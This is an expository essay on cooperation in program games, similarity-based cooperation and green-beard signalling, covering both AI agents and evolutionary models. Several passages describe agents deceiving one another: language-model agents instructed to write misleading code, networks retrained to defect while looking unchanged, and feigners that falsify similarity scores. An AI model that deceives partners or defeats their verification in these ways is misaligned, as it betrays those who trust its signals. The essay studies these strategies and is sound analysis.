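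Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their set-up. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues add that such access would be unusual even among artificial agents. They study it as a limiting case because real agents usually know something about each other but not everything.

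Duclaux and colleagues examine what happens between those extremes. In their model, each program receives only a belief about what the other might be. They say a player has undetectable deviations if he can always swap his program for another that makes whatever move he likes but looks the same to his opponent. If both players can do this, the only stable outcome in which neither picks a program at random is mutual defection, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. This holds even if Ada and Ben learn a great deal about each other's programs, as long as neither would notice the other's change from cooperating to defecting.

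Partial information can still be useful. One of their programs cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to the other program cooperating. Suppose Ada sets the threshold at 80% and can tell only that Ben's program is either FairBot, with probability 90%, or a defector that looks the same. Her program cooperates, and one time in ten Ben's defects and hers gets 0. In the researchers' experiments, players could sustain more cooperation when transparency was greater.

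Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions might act like FairBots. Two companies could inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, signing the statement could make it true, even though it isn't a contract. But a company's rules don't determine everything its managers do, and inspectors might miss a private instruction to ignore those rules, so each company would still have to trust that nothing outside the documents determines the other's decision.

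Being readable can also be dangerous. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes earlier research in which agents that could simulate each other sometimes ended up worse off, because simulation made new threats possible. A blackmailer who can read an agent's program can see whether it will pay him, just as clearly as Ada can see whether it will cooperate.

### Neural networks

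A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than on a line of code such as "defect against Isaac's agent". A large language model has billions of weights. A developer can publish them, and anyone can check whether two sets are identical, so CliqueBot's test still works. But a network's output also depends on its input. If Ada and Ben run the same language model, Ben's may still defect because he has privately instructed it to, so the comparison has to cover their instructions too.

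FairBot's test is much harder to apply. Ada would need a proof that Ben's network will cooperate in this exchange, and nobody knows how to derive one from its billions of weights. Someone could make the equivalent of Steve's change by training a network a little further, so that it defects in one game and otherwise behaves as before. Its weights would then differ slightly from the original's, but harmless extra training would change them too.

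Critch and colleagues see some reason to expect their results to extend to general reasoners that don't use formal proofs. Such a reasoner would need to be able to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and to represent those derivations and how much effort they take. These conditions concern how well an agent can reason about others, and meeting them wouldn't make the other agent's weights any easier to understand.

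Ada could instead test Ben's network in sample games. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if she sees only how it behaves on test inputs, Ben can change its behaviour on all other inputs without her noticing. Testing deters him only if his network can't distinguish the real game from a test. She might also use a single similarity score, which can give her useful information without a full explanation of either network.

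A language model can avoid the problem by writing an ordinary program to play for it. The program's text then determines the move, whatever went on inside the model, and may be short enough to read. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls program games a natural model for interactions between AI agents.

### Language models as readers and authors

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can tell what such programs will do. They asked models whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The models saw the original code, a version without comments or meaningful program names, and a version that also replaced all remaining names with random strings.

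The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code, 88.0% without comments and program names, and 84.2% with every name scrambled. It was evidently following the code's logic and not just relying on comments and names. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

A reader that was 84% accurate and made mistakes equally often on sincere programs and feigners would trust 84% of the sincere programs and 16% of the feigners. The ratio of those rates is a little over 5, which would satisfy Gauthier's condition whenever more than about a quarter of programs were sincere. Newer models may well read code better than o4-mini. But the test removed helpful comments without adding false ones, and its programs came from a research library, whereas a feigner would try to fool the reader by choosing the kind of code that readers get wrong.

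Another experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner was closer to feigning. Agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped, including through the way they presented their code. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches the agents could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's previous code.

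Programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead were common only among the agents told to deceive. These agents did not score much better than their opponents. Both they and the plain score-maximisers exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately.

This is encouraging, but something other than reading code may have protected the cooperative agents. Their games had repeated rounds, so a program could answer a defection by defecting in a later round. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that, as the agents came to rely on what had happened in earlier matches. In a single round between strangers, agents would have no earlier matches to rely on and no chance to retaliate.

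Glass entered nine strategies, written in ordinary prose, in a game with a single decision: one strategy controls a sum of money and either splits it equally with the other or keeps it all. A language model read both strategies and judged what the first would do, covering every pairing in both roles. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, all seven strategies whose decisions depended on the recipient kept the money when the recipient was a strategy that openly kept everything. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of Claude's decisions.

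Glass's game also has an equivalent of two FairBots meeting. A strategy called Mirror shares with a recipient only if the recipient would share with it. When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and keeping are equally consistent with the strategy's text. The model chose to share without needing Löb's theorem, and Glass attributes that choice to the model rather than the strategy.

None of the nine documents contained a promise to share that concealed a plan to take. The nearest case is Cooperation coalition, a strategy that shares only with cooperative strategies that aren't overly generous. Its document openly describes whom it will take from, yet four strategies shared with it and got nothing back. One of them shares with everyone, and the other three decide based on general traits, such as whether a document seems cooperative or kind, or whether copies of the strategy would cooperate with each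 other.

Mirror was never exploited this way. Like FairBot's, its choice depends only on how the other strategy would treat it, and it shared only with strategies that shared in return. Mirror's success depends on the judge reading each document correctly, and Glass didn't test whether the judge would do so when an author was trying to mislead it.

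## The reply that a measured similarity score makes feigning costly

Ada may not need to read Ben's code. Suppose she instead receives a single number that measures how differently their programs behave, and that programming his to defect more would raise the number. Ben could then no longer make his program defect while making it look like hers.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues developed this idea in *Similarity-based cooperation* (2022), which later appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023). They wanted to avoid three problems with agents that read each other's code. First, developers seldom reveal everything. OpenAI, for example, had published the design of its language model GPT-3 but not the weights. Second, full access makes many different outcomes stable, and in some games a few of these are worse for everyone than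 ordinary play. Third, if two neural networks read each other, at least one has to take in a network as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

### Policies that receive one number

In their model, Ada and Ben each submit a policy, a rule for turning a number into a move. The number measures how different the two policies are. Each policy gets its own reading, which is the true difference plus random noise. CliqueBot is the strictest policy of this kind, since it cooperates only when there is no difference.

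Ben chooses his policy before anyone measures it, so his choice affects Ada's move, as it would in a program game. Here the effect comes through the similarity score she reads.

### Why defecting more costs more than it gains

In the researchers' main example, a player gets 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each policy is defined by a threshold and cooperates only if its reading is at or below that threshold. The true difference between two policies is the distance between their thresholds, and the noise in each reading is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

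If both players choose a threshold of 1, the true difference is zero and no reading exceeds 1. Both always cooperate and get 3.

Now suppose Ben lowers his threshold by d, where d is at most 1/2.

- Ada's reading becomes d plus noise. It exceeds her threshold of 1 with probability d, and she then defects.
- Ben's reading also rises by d, while his threshold is d lower. He therefore defects with probability 2d.

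A player in this game gains 1 point by defecting and 3 points if the other cooperates. Ben defects twice as often as Ada, so he averages 2d + 3(1 − d), or 3 − d. He loses 3 points each time she defects and gains only 1 each time he does. Raising his threshold wouldn't help either, because he already cooperates every time, and Ada would defect more if his policy looked different from hers.

With the standard payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Ada's cooperation is worth only 2 points to Ben. He then averages 2d + 2(1 − d), which is 2 whatever d is, so he is indifferent. The table gives the results for both sets of payoffs. In its last row, Ben's policy always defects, but Ada gets the same reading as she would for an exact copy of her own policy.

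| Ben's policy | Ben defects | Ada defects | Ben's points (4, 3, 1, 0) | Ben's points (3, 2, 1, 0) | Ada's points (3, 2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold as Ada | 0% | 0% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold lower by 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 2.9 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Threshold lower by 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 2.75 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Threshold lower by 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Threshold lower by 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
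| Always defects, but reads as identical | 100% | 0% | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Ben's indifference does little to protect Ada. Under the standard payoffs, he can lower his threshold by 0.5 without reducing his own average, while hers falls from 2 to 0.5. For her to be safe from a self-interested partner, cooperation has to be worth more than twice what a player gains by defecting. If it were worth only 1.5 points, Ben would average 1.5 + 0.5d and would gain by being slightly less cooperative than she is.

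Mutual cooperation is also only one of the stable outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any threshold between 0 and 1 is stable if both players choose it, and so is mutual defection. Two players with thresholds of 0.4 would each cooperate 40% of the time, and neither could gain by changing alone. If Ada chose 1 and Ben chose 0.4, he would always defect and she would cooperate 40% of the time. Under the standard payoffs, he would average 1.8 to her 0.6, even though he might have chosen his threshold in good faith.

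### How noise affects the result

Noisier readings do not make cooperation harder in this example. If the noise ranged from 0 to 100,000, both players could choose a threshold of 100,000 and the calculation would come out the same. This is because the thresholds, and so the differences between policies, can be as large as the players like. If the true difference could never exceed 1, noise on that scale would obscure it, and Ben could defect with almost no effect on Ada's reading.

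The shape of the noise matters more. Suppose it follows a bell curve centred on zero, so that small errors are more common than large ones. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under the standard payoffs, players in equilibrium then defect at least half the time, however small the errors are.

Suppose both thresholds are above zero and Ben lowers his by a small amount. Ada now also defects when her noise falls in a narrow strip just below her threshold. Ben also defects when his falls in that strip or in the next one down, which is equally wide. With the standard payoffs, he gains if the lower strip is more likely than the upper one, which it is because it lies nearer the centre of the curve. He was indifferent under uniform noise because it makes the two strips equally likely.

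Higher stakes largely solve this problem. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, lowering the threshold benefits a player only if the lower strip is more than twice as likely as the upper one. Both players can then keep thresholds at which they cooperate about 95% of the time. They can't reach 100%, because a bell curve has no upper limit, so some readings will exceed any threshold.

### A feigner with a perfect score

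The last row of the table shows the feigner's case. Ben always defects, but Ada's policy receives the same reading it would get from its own copy, so she cooperates. He gets 4 under the researchers' payoffs and 3 under the standard ones, in each case one point more than a sincere cooperator gets. Her threshold doesn't protect her because the reading is her policy's only input.

The deterrent therefore depends on a score that Ben can't change without changing how he plays. Oesterheld and colleagues assume such a score and, as Kundu and colleagues point out, take its construction "as given". In their comparison game, which has no such score, each player picks one of 100 tags and a rule for responding to the other's tag. The choice of tag doesn't limit the choice of rule, and both players defect in every equilibrium. Ben's announcement that he follows FDT is like one of these tags because it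 doesn't limit how he plays.

A score that a feigner can sometimes falsify falls between a perfectly credible score and a mere tag. The researchers sketch a variant in which each player tries to make the other's reading zero. If the attempt fails, the other player gets the usual noisy reading and never learns of the attempt.

Let t be the probability that Ben's tampering works, and suppose he submits a policy that always defects. Ada cooperates if the tampering works and defects if it fails. Under the standard payoffs, Ben averages 1 + 2t, compared with 2 for cooperating, so feigning is better for him if t is above 1/2. Under the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, he averages 1 + 3t, compared with 3 for cooperating, so feigning is better for him only if t is above 2/3.

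These limits agree with the earlier threshold for the correlation of choices. Ada always cooperates if Ben does, and cooperates with probability t if he defects. The correlation is therefore 1 − t, and with the standard payoffs it has to exceed one half for Ben to do better by cooperating. A self-interested Ben will therefore cooperate even if he can falsify the score 40% of the time. But if he feigns anyway, Ada gets 0 whenever he succeeds.

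Assuming that failed attempts go unnoticed favours the feigner, because he then loses nothing by trying. If Ada could detect tampering with her reading, she could defect whenever she found it.

### The score has to measure the decision at hand

A similarity score that nobody can fake may still be useless if it measures the wrong thing. Oesterheld said in an AXRP interview (2023) that the players need to know how similarly they play the present game. Telling them that they are exact copies would be enough, but telling them that they are 99% the same might not be, because the remaining 1% could be the part that decides whether to cooperate, like the line Steve added to Isaac's agent.

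An example in the appendix to *Similarity-based cooperation* can be used to work out how much this matters. The policies in it cooperate less often as the reading rises. The difference between two policies is the gap between their rates of cooperation, averaged over a range of possible readings. Near-copies get only the lowest of these readings when they meet, so the average may include many readings that never arise in play.

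Suppose Ada's policy always cooperates at a reading of 0 and never cooperates at 0.2 or above, with the probability of cooperating falling steadily in between. The noise is uniform from 0 to 0.1. Ben copies her policy but makes it defect 10 percentage points more often, only at the readings it will actually receive.

If the score averages over readings from 0 to 1, those readings make up a tenth of the range, and Ben's change raises the difference by 0.01. Ada then defects 5 percentage points more often. Ben's own reading rises too, so he defects 15 points more often in total. Under the standard payoffs, he gains 0.15 from his own extra defections and loses 0.10 from Ada's. If the score averages only over readings from 0 to 0.2, the same change raises the difference by 0.05. Ada then defects 25 points more often and Ben 35 points more often, so he gains 0.35 and loses 0.50.

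Ben's policy is equally treacherous in both cases, but he gains from it only when the score also counts situations that never occur, which makes his change affect the score less. The designer of a score should therefore not try to make it as comprehensive as possible.

Filan, interviewing Oesterheld, raised the opposite worry, that agents relying on such scores would be too cliquish. He thought two agents should still count as similar if both want to cooperate with willing partners but disagree about what to do when cooperation breaks down. Oesterheld agreed that a score could allow for this by comparing only what the policies do against a similar opponent, which he thought was roughly the least information that would support cooperation. This would also remove one source of dilution, because differences in how agents treat dissimilar opponents would no longer affect the score.

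### What outcomes a score can support

A difference value can also make outcomes other than mutual cooperation stable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which in game theory usually means a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. For any outcome in which each player gets more than the other could hold them to, some way of measuring difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. In Ada and Ben's game, this covers every outcome that gives both of them more than 1 point. Programs that read each other's full code can support the same set of outcomes.

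The proof needs only two readings, 0 and 1. The measure gives 0 when Ada and Ben submit the intended pair of policies and 1 when either submits anything else. At a reading of 1, each policy does whatever most limits the other player's score, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Neither player can then gain by changing policies.

Some of these outcomes are lopsided. Under the standard payoffs, one equilibrium has Ada always cooperating while Ben defects a third of the time, so she averages about 1.33 points and he averages about 2.33. She accepts this because any other policy would give her a reading of 1 and leave her with 1 point. But the measure that supports this outcome hardly measures similarity, since it treats Ada's and Ben's different policies as identical and two copies of Ada's policy as different. A player who could choose how to measure similarity might gain more from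 that than from feigning. Still, that player couldn't push Ada below 1 point in equilibrium, whereas a feigner with a falsified score leaves her with 0.

Their uniqueness theorem rules out lopsided bargains like this one when the game and the measure meet certain conditions.

- The game is symmetric, and each move adds a fixed amount to each player's score whatever the other player does. The prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs qualifies, because cooperating always gives the partner 2 points and defecting always gives oneself 1.
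- The measure treats both players alike.
- No policy looks more similar to Ada's than an exact copy does.
- High readings carry little information, so a player who is willing to look as different as possible can still play in any way.

Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. The proof relies mainly on imitation. If Ben were doing worse than Ada, he could often do better by submitting a copy of her policy, which would look at least as similar to hers as his own did.

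In one of the researchers' examples of a failed condition, the measure treats the players differently. Ada's reading is always accurate, but Ben's sometimes shows a difference when their policies are identical. If this happens 5% of the time, he defects that often. Under the standard payoffs, Ben then does better despite having worse information, averaging 2.05 to Ada's 1.9. Ada can't improve on this, because any other policy would make both of them defect.

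The uniqueness theorem guarantees equal payoffs but not cooperation. A similarity measure that always gave the same reading would meet the theorem's conditions, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that the players would then be in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where both defect and get a payoff of 1.

### Can neural networks learn to use a score?

A cooperative equilibrium is of little use if agents can't find it. To test whether they can, Oesterheld and colleagues built a harder version of the prisoner's dilemma for small neural networks of about 9,000 parameters. A network cooperates by computing one complicated function of ten numbers and defects by computing another. It can also do something in between. Each player's payoff is −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect.

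The difference value was the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise. The researchers calculated it with the same 50 sets of inputs that determined the payoffs, so it measured only behaviour in this game. They then trained the networks in turn, adjusting each to do as well as possible against the other.

Networks that started from random settings learned to defect. Over 26 runs they averaged −5.257, slightly worse than full defection, probably because they also had to learn to compute the defecting function. A network gains by cooperating with similar partners only if its partner already does the same, and randomly generated networks don't, so neither network would have gained by starting.

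The researchers got round this by briefly pretraining each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. Afterwards, all the networks cooperated at low readings and moved towards defection at higher ones. When they then trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two players in a run usually got almost the same payoff, as the uniqueness theorem would suggest.

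To check that these outcomes were stable, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each network. In 25 of the 26 successful runs, none of the changes improved a network's payoff, and in the other run three did. Before the networks trained against each other, nearly half of such changes were improvements. This is good evidence that small departures from cooperation didn't raise a network's payoff, but a feigner would search deliberately for a weakness, and random changes are unlikely to reveal one that takes many coordinated adjustments to exploit.

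The networks found some weaknesses during training. They cooperated almost fully when they first met, then quickly lost part of that cooperation. Oesterheld suggested in the interview that many pretrained networks cooperated about equally at every reading from 0 to 0.1. A partner could then defect a little more, let the reading drift up to 0.1 and lose almost nothing. He also said that once a network cooperates with its own copies only 60% of the time, its partner has no incentive that would bring the rate back to 100%.

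*Similarity-based cooperation* also warns that a pretrained network may reduce its cooperation too slowly as the reading rises, and cooperate with opponents that are too dissimilar. Pretraining teaches a network to distinguish copies of itself from random opponents, but a feigner is neither, because someone has trained it to do well. The researchers suspect that fixing this would require training methods that account for how each network's policy changes the other's incentives. They tried an existing method of this kind, and it sometimes produced cooperation without any pretraining, but the cooperation often disappeared when they reran the same settings from a different random starting point.

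## Can honest signals survive imitators?

Most populations have no designer who can measure how alike their members are, so the members have to rely on signals that others can copy. The case for feigning implies that imitators will multiply until nobody trusts such a signal. Several game theorists and biologists accept that this can happen to any one signal, but not that it ends cooperation in general. When imitators spoil a signal, cooperators can switch to another, and cooperation can keep coming back if they switch quickly enough.

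In the models behind this argument, individuals inherit their strategies or copy them from others, rather than using a decision theory to choose them. Strategies that earn more become more common. An imitator is an individual that has the signal but doesn't cooperate, and it doesn't have to intend anything.

### The secret handshake

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if any sufficiently small group that plays differently earns less than everyone else. Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Observations on Cooperation*, explain why defection meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma. Rare mutants who cooperate with the defectors around them lose points. Those who defect against the majority could get ahead only by cooperating with one another, but they can't tell which players are fellow mutants.

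In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) gave the mutants a way to find each other that he called the secret handshake. His mutant sends a signal that nobody else uses, and sending it does not itself lower the mutant's payoff. The mutant cooperates with anyone who sends the same signal and defects against everyone else.

Suppose a share x of Ada's population are handshakers of this kind and the rest are defectors. A handshaker gets 2 from another handshaker and 1 from a defector, so it averages 1 + x. A defector gets 1 from everyone. Handshakers therefore average more than defectors as soon as there are two of them, and they can spread until everyone gets 2. Mutants who cooperated with everybody would always average one point less than the defectors around them.

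Robson's main example is a coordination game, where players do best by making the same choice and one shared choice is better for both than the other. Handshakers can permanently move a population from the worse choice to the better one, because nobody then gains by switching back. He concluded that a population can reach cooperation only temporarily in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but he thought the argument made cooperation ultimately inevitable in the repeated game.

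### Imitation and the next handshake

*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) studies what happens after handshakers take over. In its model, mutants can send a signal before each round, which may lower their payoff, and can base their move on whether the opponent sends the same signal. Handshakers invade a population of defectors, as in Robson's argument. Then other mutants copy the handshake and defect against everyone. Once these imitators have replaced the handshakers, a new group can invade with a different handshake, so play can cycle between cooperation and defection.

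In the working paper, Wiseman and Yilankaya find that cooperation occurs half the time on average in the limit as mutations become extremely rare. In the version published in 2001, they say only that it occurs a positive fraction of the time.

A figure like one half could arise if mutations are very rare. Nearly everyone then plays the same strategy at any given time, and each period of cooperation or defection lasts until the right mutant appears and spreads. If both kinds of period last equally long, the population cooperates half the time. In Ada's game, members would then average 1.5 points over the long run, before subtracting any points spent on signals, compared with 1 if everyone always defected. If periods of cooperation lasted twice as long as periods of defection, the average would be about 1.67.

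Wiseman and Yilankaya ran simulations with mutation rates above zero and found that cooperation could last for long periods. Cooperation generally did better when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and when a player gained little by defecting alone. In some cases, to their surprise, raising the payoff for defecting alone increased cooperation.

These results partly support both sides. Imitators do destroy each handshake, as the case for feigning predicts, but the population can leave mutual defection afterwards.

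### Green beards and false beards

Biologists arrived at the same problem from genetics. William Hamilton imagined a gene that leads its carriers to help one another even when they aren't relatives, and Richard Dawkins named it the green-beard gene, after an imaginary label. According to the review *Selfish genetic elements*, such a gene, or set of closely linked genes, gives carriers a visible label, lets them recognise it in others, and makes them help those who have it.

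Natural selection can favour such a gene even though helping reduces the helper's own reproduction, because the help goes to other carriers. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if the recipient's gain in reproduction, multiplied by the relatedness of the two individuals, exceeds the helper's loss. For a green beard, relatedness is measured at this one gene. It can be thought of as the difference between the probability that a carrier's partner has the gene and the probability that a non-carrier's partner has it.

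In Ada's game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so relatedness has to exceed one half, as does the correlation of choices. In both cases, cooperators have to receive cooperation sufficiently more often than defectors do.

A false beard has the green-beard label but doesn't help others who have it. It is the genetic counterpart of a feigner, and like a feigner it does better than the true cooperators because it receives help without giving any. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* describes how a mutation can produce a false beard by switching off the helping but not the label, and concludes that altruism of this kind should be short-lived.

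The traditional answer is that one gene, or several very tightly linked ones, would have to produce both the label and the help. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that biologists expected green beards to be rare because few genes seemed likely to do both.

### Models with many tags

Some models instead let beards come in different colours. Each individual has a tag, an arbitrary label such as a colour or a number, and helps those with the same or a similar tag.

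Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) published an influential early model in which tags could take any value on a continuous scale. Each agent helped those whose tags were close enough to its own, and cooperation emerged although no one met the same partner again. But Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, point out that agents in this model could not cheat others with the same tag, because even the least generous agent had to help its exact likeness. The model therefore excludes, by assumption, imitators that carry the tag but don't help, so it can't show whether cooperation would survive them.

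Jansen and van Baalen (2006) allowed for cheats. In their model, one gene sets the colour of the tag and another determines whether its carrier helps, so a defector can have any colour. Individuals interact with their neighbours, and many colours can coexist. Cooperation reached high levels even where the grouping of neighbours alone would not have produced it. They called the continual change of colours "beard chromodynamics".

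Traulsen and Nowak simplified the idea by removing the neighbourhoods. One of their simulations has 50 individuals, each with a coloured tag and a strategy. A cooperator gives up 0.5 points to give 1 point to a partner with the same tag, and nobody helps a partner with a different tag. At each step, a randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's tag and strategy, which is more likely if the other is earning more. Occasionally, an individual switches to a random strategy instead.

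A full cycle in that simulation runs as follows.

1. Everyone starts as a red cooperator and earns 0.5 points from each encounter.
2. Red defectors appear and take over at around step 1,200. A red defector earns 1 point from each red cooperator, but once the cooperators have gone, everyone earns nothing.
3. A blue cooperator appears. It has nobody to help and also earns nothing, so at first only chance determines whether its type spreads. Once there are several blue cooperators, they help one another and earn more than the red defectors. Blue cooperation is established at around step 4,500.
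4. Blue defectors invade at around step 6,000, and cooperation collapses again.

The second collapse comes about 4,800 steps after the first, and each individual makes about 96 comparisons in that time. The population cooperates for roughly 1,500 of those steps, a little under a third. This proportion comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of the long-run average.

A red cooperator could not have restarted cooperation in the third stage, because the red defectors would have exploited it. New cooperators need a tag that no defector is using. In a very large population, or one with frequent mutations, every tag may have a few defectors, leaving new cooperators without a safe one. In Traulsen and Nowak's simulations, cooperation can still evolve at high mutation rates, but only if the benefit of help is large enough relative to what the helper gives up.

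One suggested human example is file-sharing networks, where some members contribute good files and others only download. A network may try to keep the downloaders out by admitting only acquaintances of existing members, but this can eventually fail, and the contributors then have to start another network.

### More tags

Traulsen and Nowak calculated when cooperators are more common than defectors on average over time. Their model has K possible tags, and a mutation is equally likely to produce any other combination of tag and strategy. B is the benefit of receiving help, and C is the cost of giving it.

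When cooperators compete with defectors who have the same tag, a cooperator gets B − C from another cooperator and −C from a defector. A defector gets B from a cooperator and nothing from another defector. When the two groups have different tags, cooperators still get B − C from each other, but neither group gets anything from the other. Of the K tags a competitor could have, one matches a given tag and K − 1 differ from it.

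Adding up these contests gives cooperators K(B − C) against their own kind and −C against defectors, while defectors get B against cooperators and 0 against their own kind. If mutations are rare and selection is weak, cooperators are more common on average when their total is larger:

- K(B − C) − C > B, or
- B/C > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

| Number of tags | Benefit must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|
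| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.67 |
| 11 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 1.02 |

In Ada's game the factor is 2, so at least four tags are needed. With a very large number of tags, cooperators have the advantage whenever the recipient gains more from help than the helper loses. Additional tags make it more likely that the next successful mutant will be a cooperator with an unused tag, but they don't make any one tag harder to imitate.

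Words offer an almost unlimited supply of tags, but this may help people like Ada less than the calculation suggests, because it assumes that defectors find the current tag by accident. If keeping one's tag while changing strategy were ten times as common as any other single change, Ada's game would require at least 22 tags. People who deliberately look for a new password might find it even faster, and human programmers can copy a rival's signal on purpose.

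### A tighter link between tag and behaviour

The number of tags matters because it affects the balance between two kinds of mutation. Let u be the rate of mutations that change only the strategy, and v the rate of those that change the strategy and the tag together. Traulsen and Nowak's general condition is

- B/C > 1 + 2u/v.

A mutation that changes only the strategy can turn a cooperator into a false beard, a defector that still carries the cooperators' tag. If the tag changes too, the new defector loses its disguise, and a defector that becomes a cooperator gets a new tag, so its old companions can't exploit it. Cooperation therefore does best when individuals can't easily change how they behave without changing how they look. A good similarity score protects Ada for much the same reason.

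When separate genes control tag and strategy, both have to mutate at once to produce a cooperator with a new tag. Traulsen and Nowak represent the genes as strings of zeros and ones. If ten digits determine the tag, one determines the strategy, and each has a one in a thousand chance of mutating, cooperation is favoured only if the recipient of help gains about 200 times what the helper loses, even with 1,024 possible tags. In a second model, some digits affect both traits. For cooperation to be favoured in Ada's game, more than two thirds of the digits that affect strategy must also affect the tag.

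Jansen and van Baalen's model put tag and strategy on separate genes and still produced high levels of cooperation, so a tight link between the two isn't always necessary. Living in neighbourhoods helped the cooperators, because a cooperator surrounded by others of its kind meets fewer defectors than it would in a population that mixes at random.

A record of past behaviour can also tie a signal to conduct. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each player sees a sample of the partner's earlier encounters with others. If the sample contains at least two encounters and shows only whether the partner was the sole defector in each, cooperation can be evolutionarily stable in any prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the highest combined payoff. Players cooperate with partners whose samples show no sole defections, sometimes defect against those with one, and always defect against those with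 two or more.

An imitator can't keep exploiting cooperators and still have a clean record, so cooperation can survive imitation in this model. But players need access to records, which strangers may not have. Defection is also stable in the model, so records alone won't get cooperation started, although a secret handshake might.

### What the cost of a signal does

Making a signal costly leaves the imitators' one-point lead intact if the cost is the same for everyone, even though costly signals are often thought to be more honest because dishonest senders can't bear the cost.

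A penalty for sending the handshake does delay the start of cooperation in the cycle. Suppose the sender loses c points in every encounter. Handshakers in a population of silent defectors then average 1 + x − c, so they come out ahead only when their share x exceeds c. With a penalty of 0.1, they would have to make up more than a tenth of the population before their numbers tended to grow.

After a collapse, however, the signal's cost helps to clear it away. Imitators who keep sending it earn 1 − c from one another, while defectors who send nothing earn 1. The silent defectors displace the imitators, and a later group of cooperators can use the signal again. If the signal were free, imitators might keep sending it indefinitely.

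A signal prolongs the cooperative period when sending it takes more points from imitators than from sincere cooperators. Suppose an imitator has a 1-point lead over a sincere cooperator, but loses 0.8 points more by sending the signal. Its lead falls to 0.2 points. In a standard model where the ratio of imitators to cooperators grows at a rate proportional to that lead, imitators would take five times as long to take over. When mutations are very rare, most of the cooperative period may pass before the first imitator appears, so slowing the spread of its descendants makes less difference.

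Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated 1,800 agents with 100 available signals, each of which reduced the sender's payoff by a fixed, randomly assigned amount of up to 0.5 points. The agents inherited tendencies to send particular signals and rules about which signals to reward with cooperation. They met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

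Cooperation survived but remained less common than defection. In most encounters, one agent cooperated and the other defected, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. A signal spread if it attracted enough cooperation to make up for the payoff agents gave up to send it, then lost its value as more agents exploited those who cooperated in response. How common a signal became depended more closely on its net payoff than on the payoff given up to send it, so signals that required a larger sacrifice had no special protection. Mutual cooperation became more common on a grid where agents played only their four nearest neighbours.

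Abolhasani and colleagues also tried to explain the simulations with a simpler calculation that ignored correlations between agents' signals and their responses, but it predicted no lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They recovered the cooperation only by including correlations produced by inheritance, rare signals and neighbourhoods. A rare signal can work, presumably because its senders have often also inherited a tendency to honour it. As others adopt the signal, a partner can infer less from it about what the sender will do.

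### Cheats among amoebae, yeast and lizards

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* provides unusually direct evidence about false beards. It lives as single cells while food is plentiful. When food runs out, the cells gather into a single structure. About 80% of them become spores, and the other 20% die forming a stalk that helps the spores disperse. A strain that contributes fewer cells to the stalk can exploit its partners.

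*Dictyostelium discoideum* cells carry a signal protein, TgrC1, and a receptor, TgrB1, which detects matching signals on other cells. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) disabled the receptor gene but left the signal intact, then mixed equal numbers of mutant and normal cells.

The mutants largely kept out of the stalk. They made about 1.4 million spores, more than seven times as many as they would have on their own, while spore production by the normal cells fell by 24%. The mutants could exploit only partners with a matching signal. The cheating stopped when the researchers gave the two strains mismatched signals or removed both genes from the mutants.

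Another mutation keeps the receptor permanently active, which makes cells contribute to the stalk more readily. These cells lost more to the cheats than normal cells did, and their spore production fell by about 37%.

So false beards can exist and profit from the tag. But they were weaker than the imitators in the models, since they produced no more than half of the spores in an equal mixture. On their own, they produced less than 3% of the possible spores, because they need signals from normal cells to develop. Ben, by contrast, still gets 1 point when he defects among other defectors.

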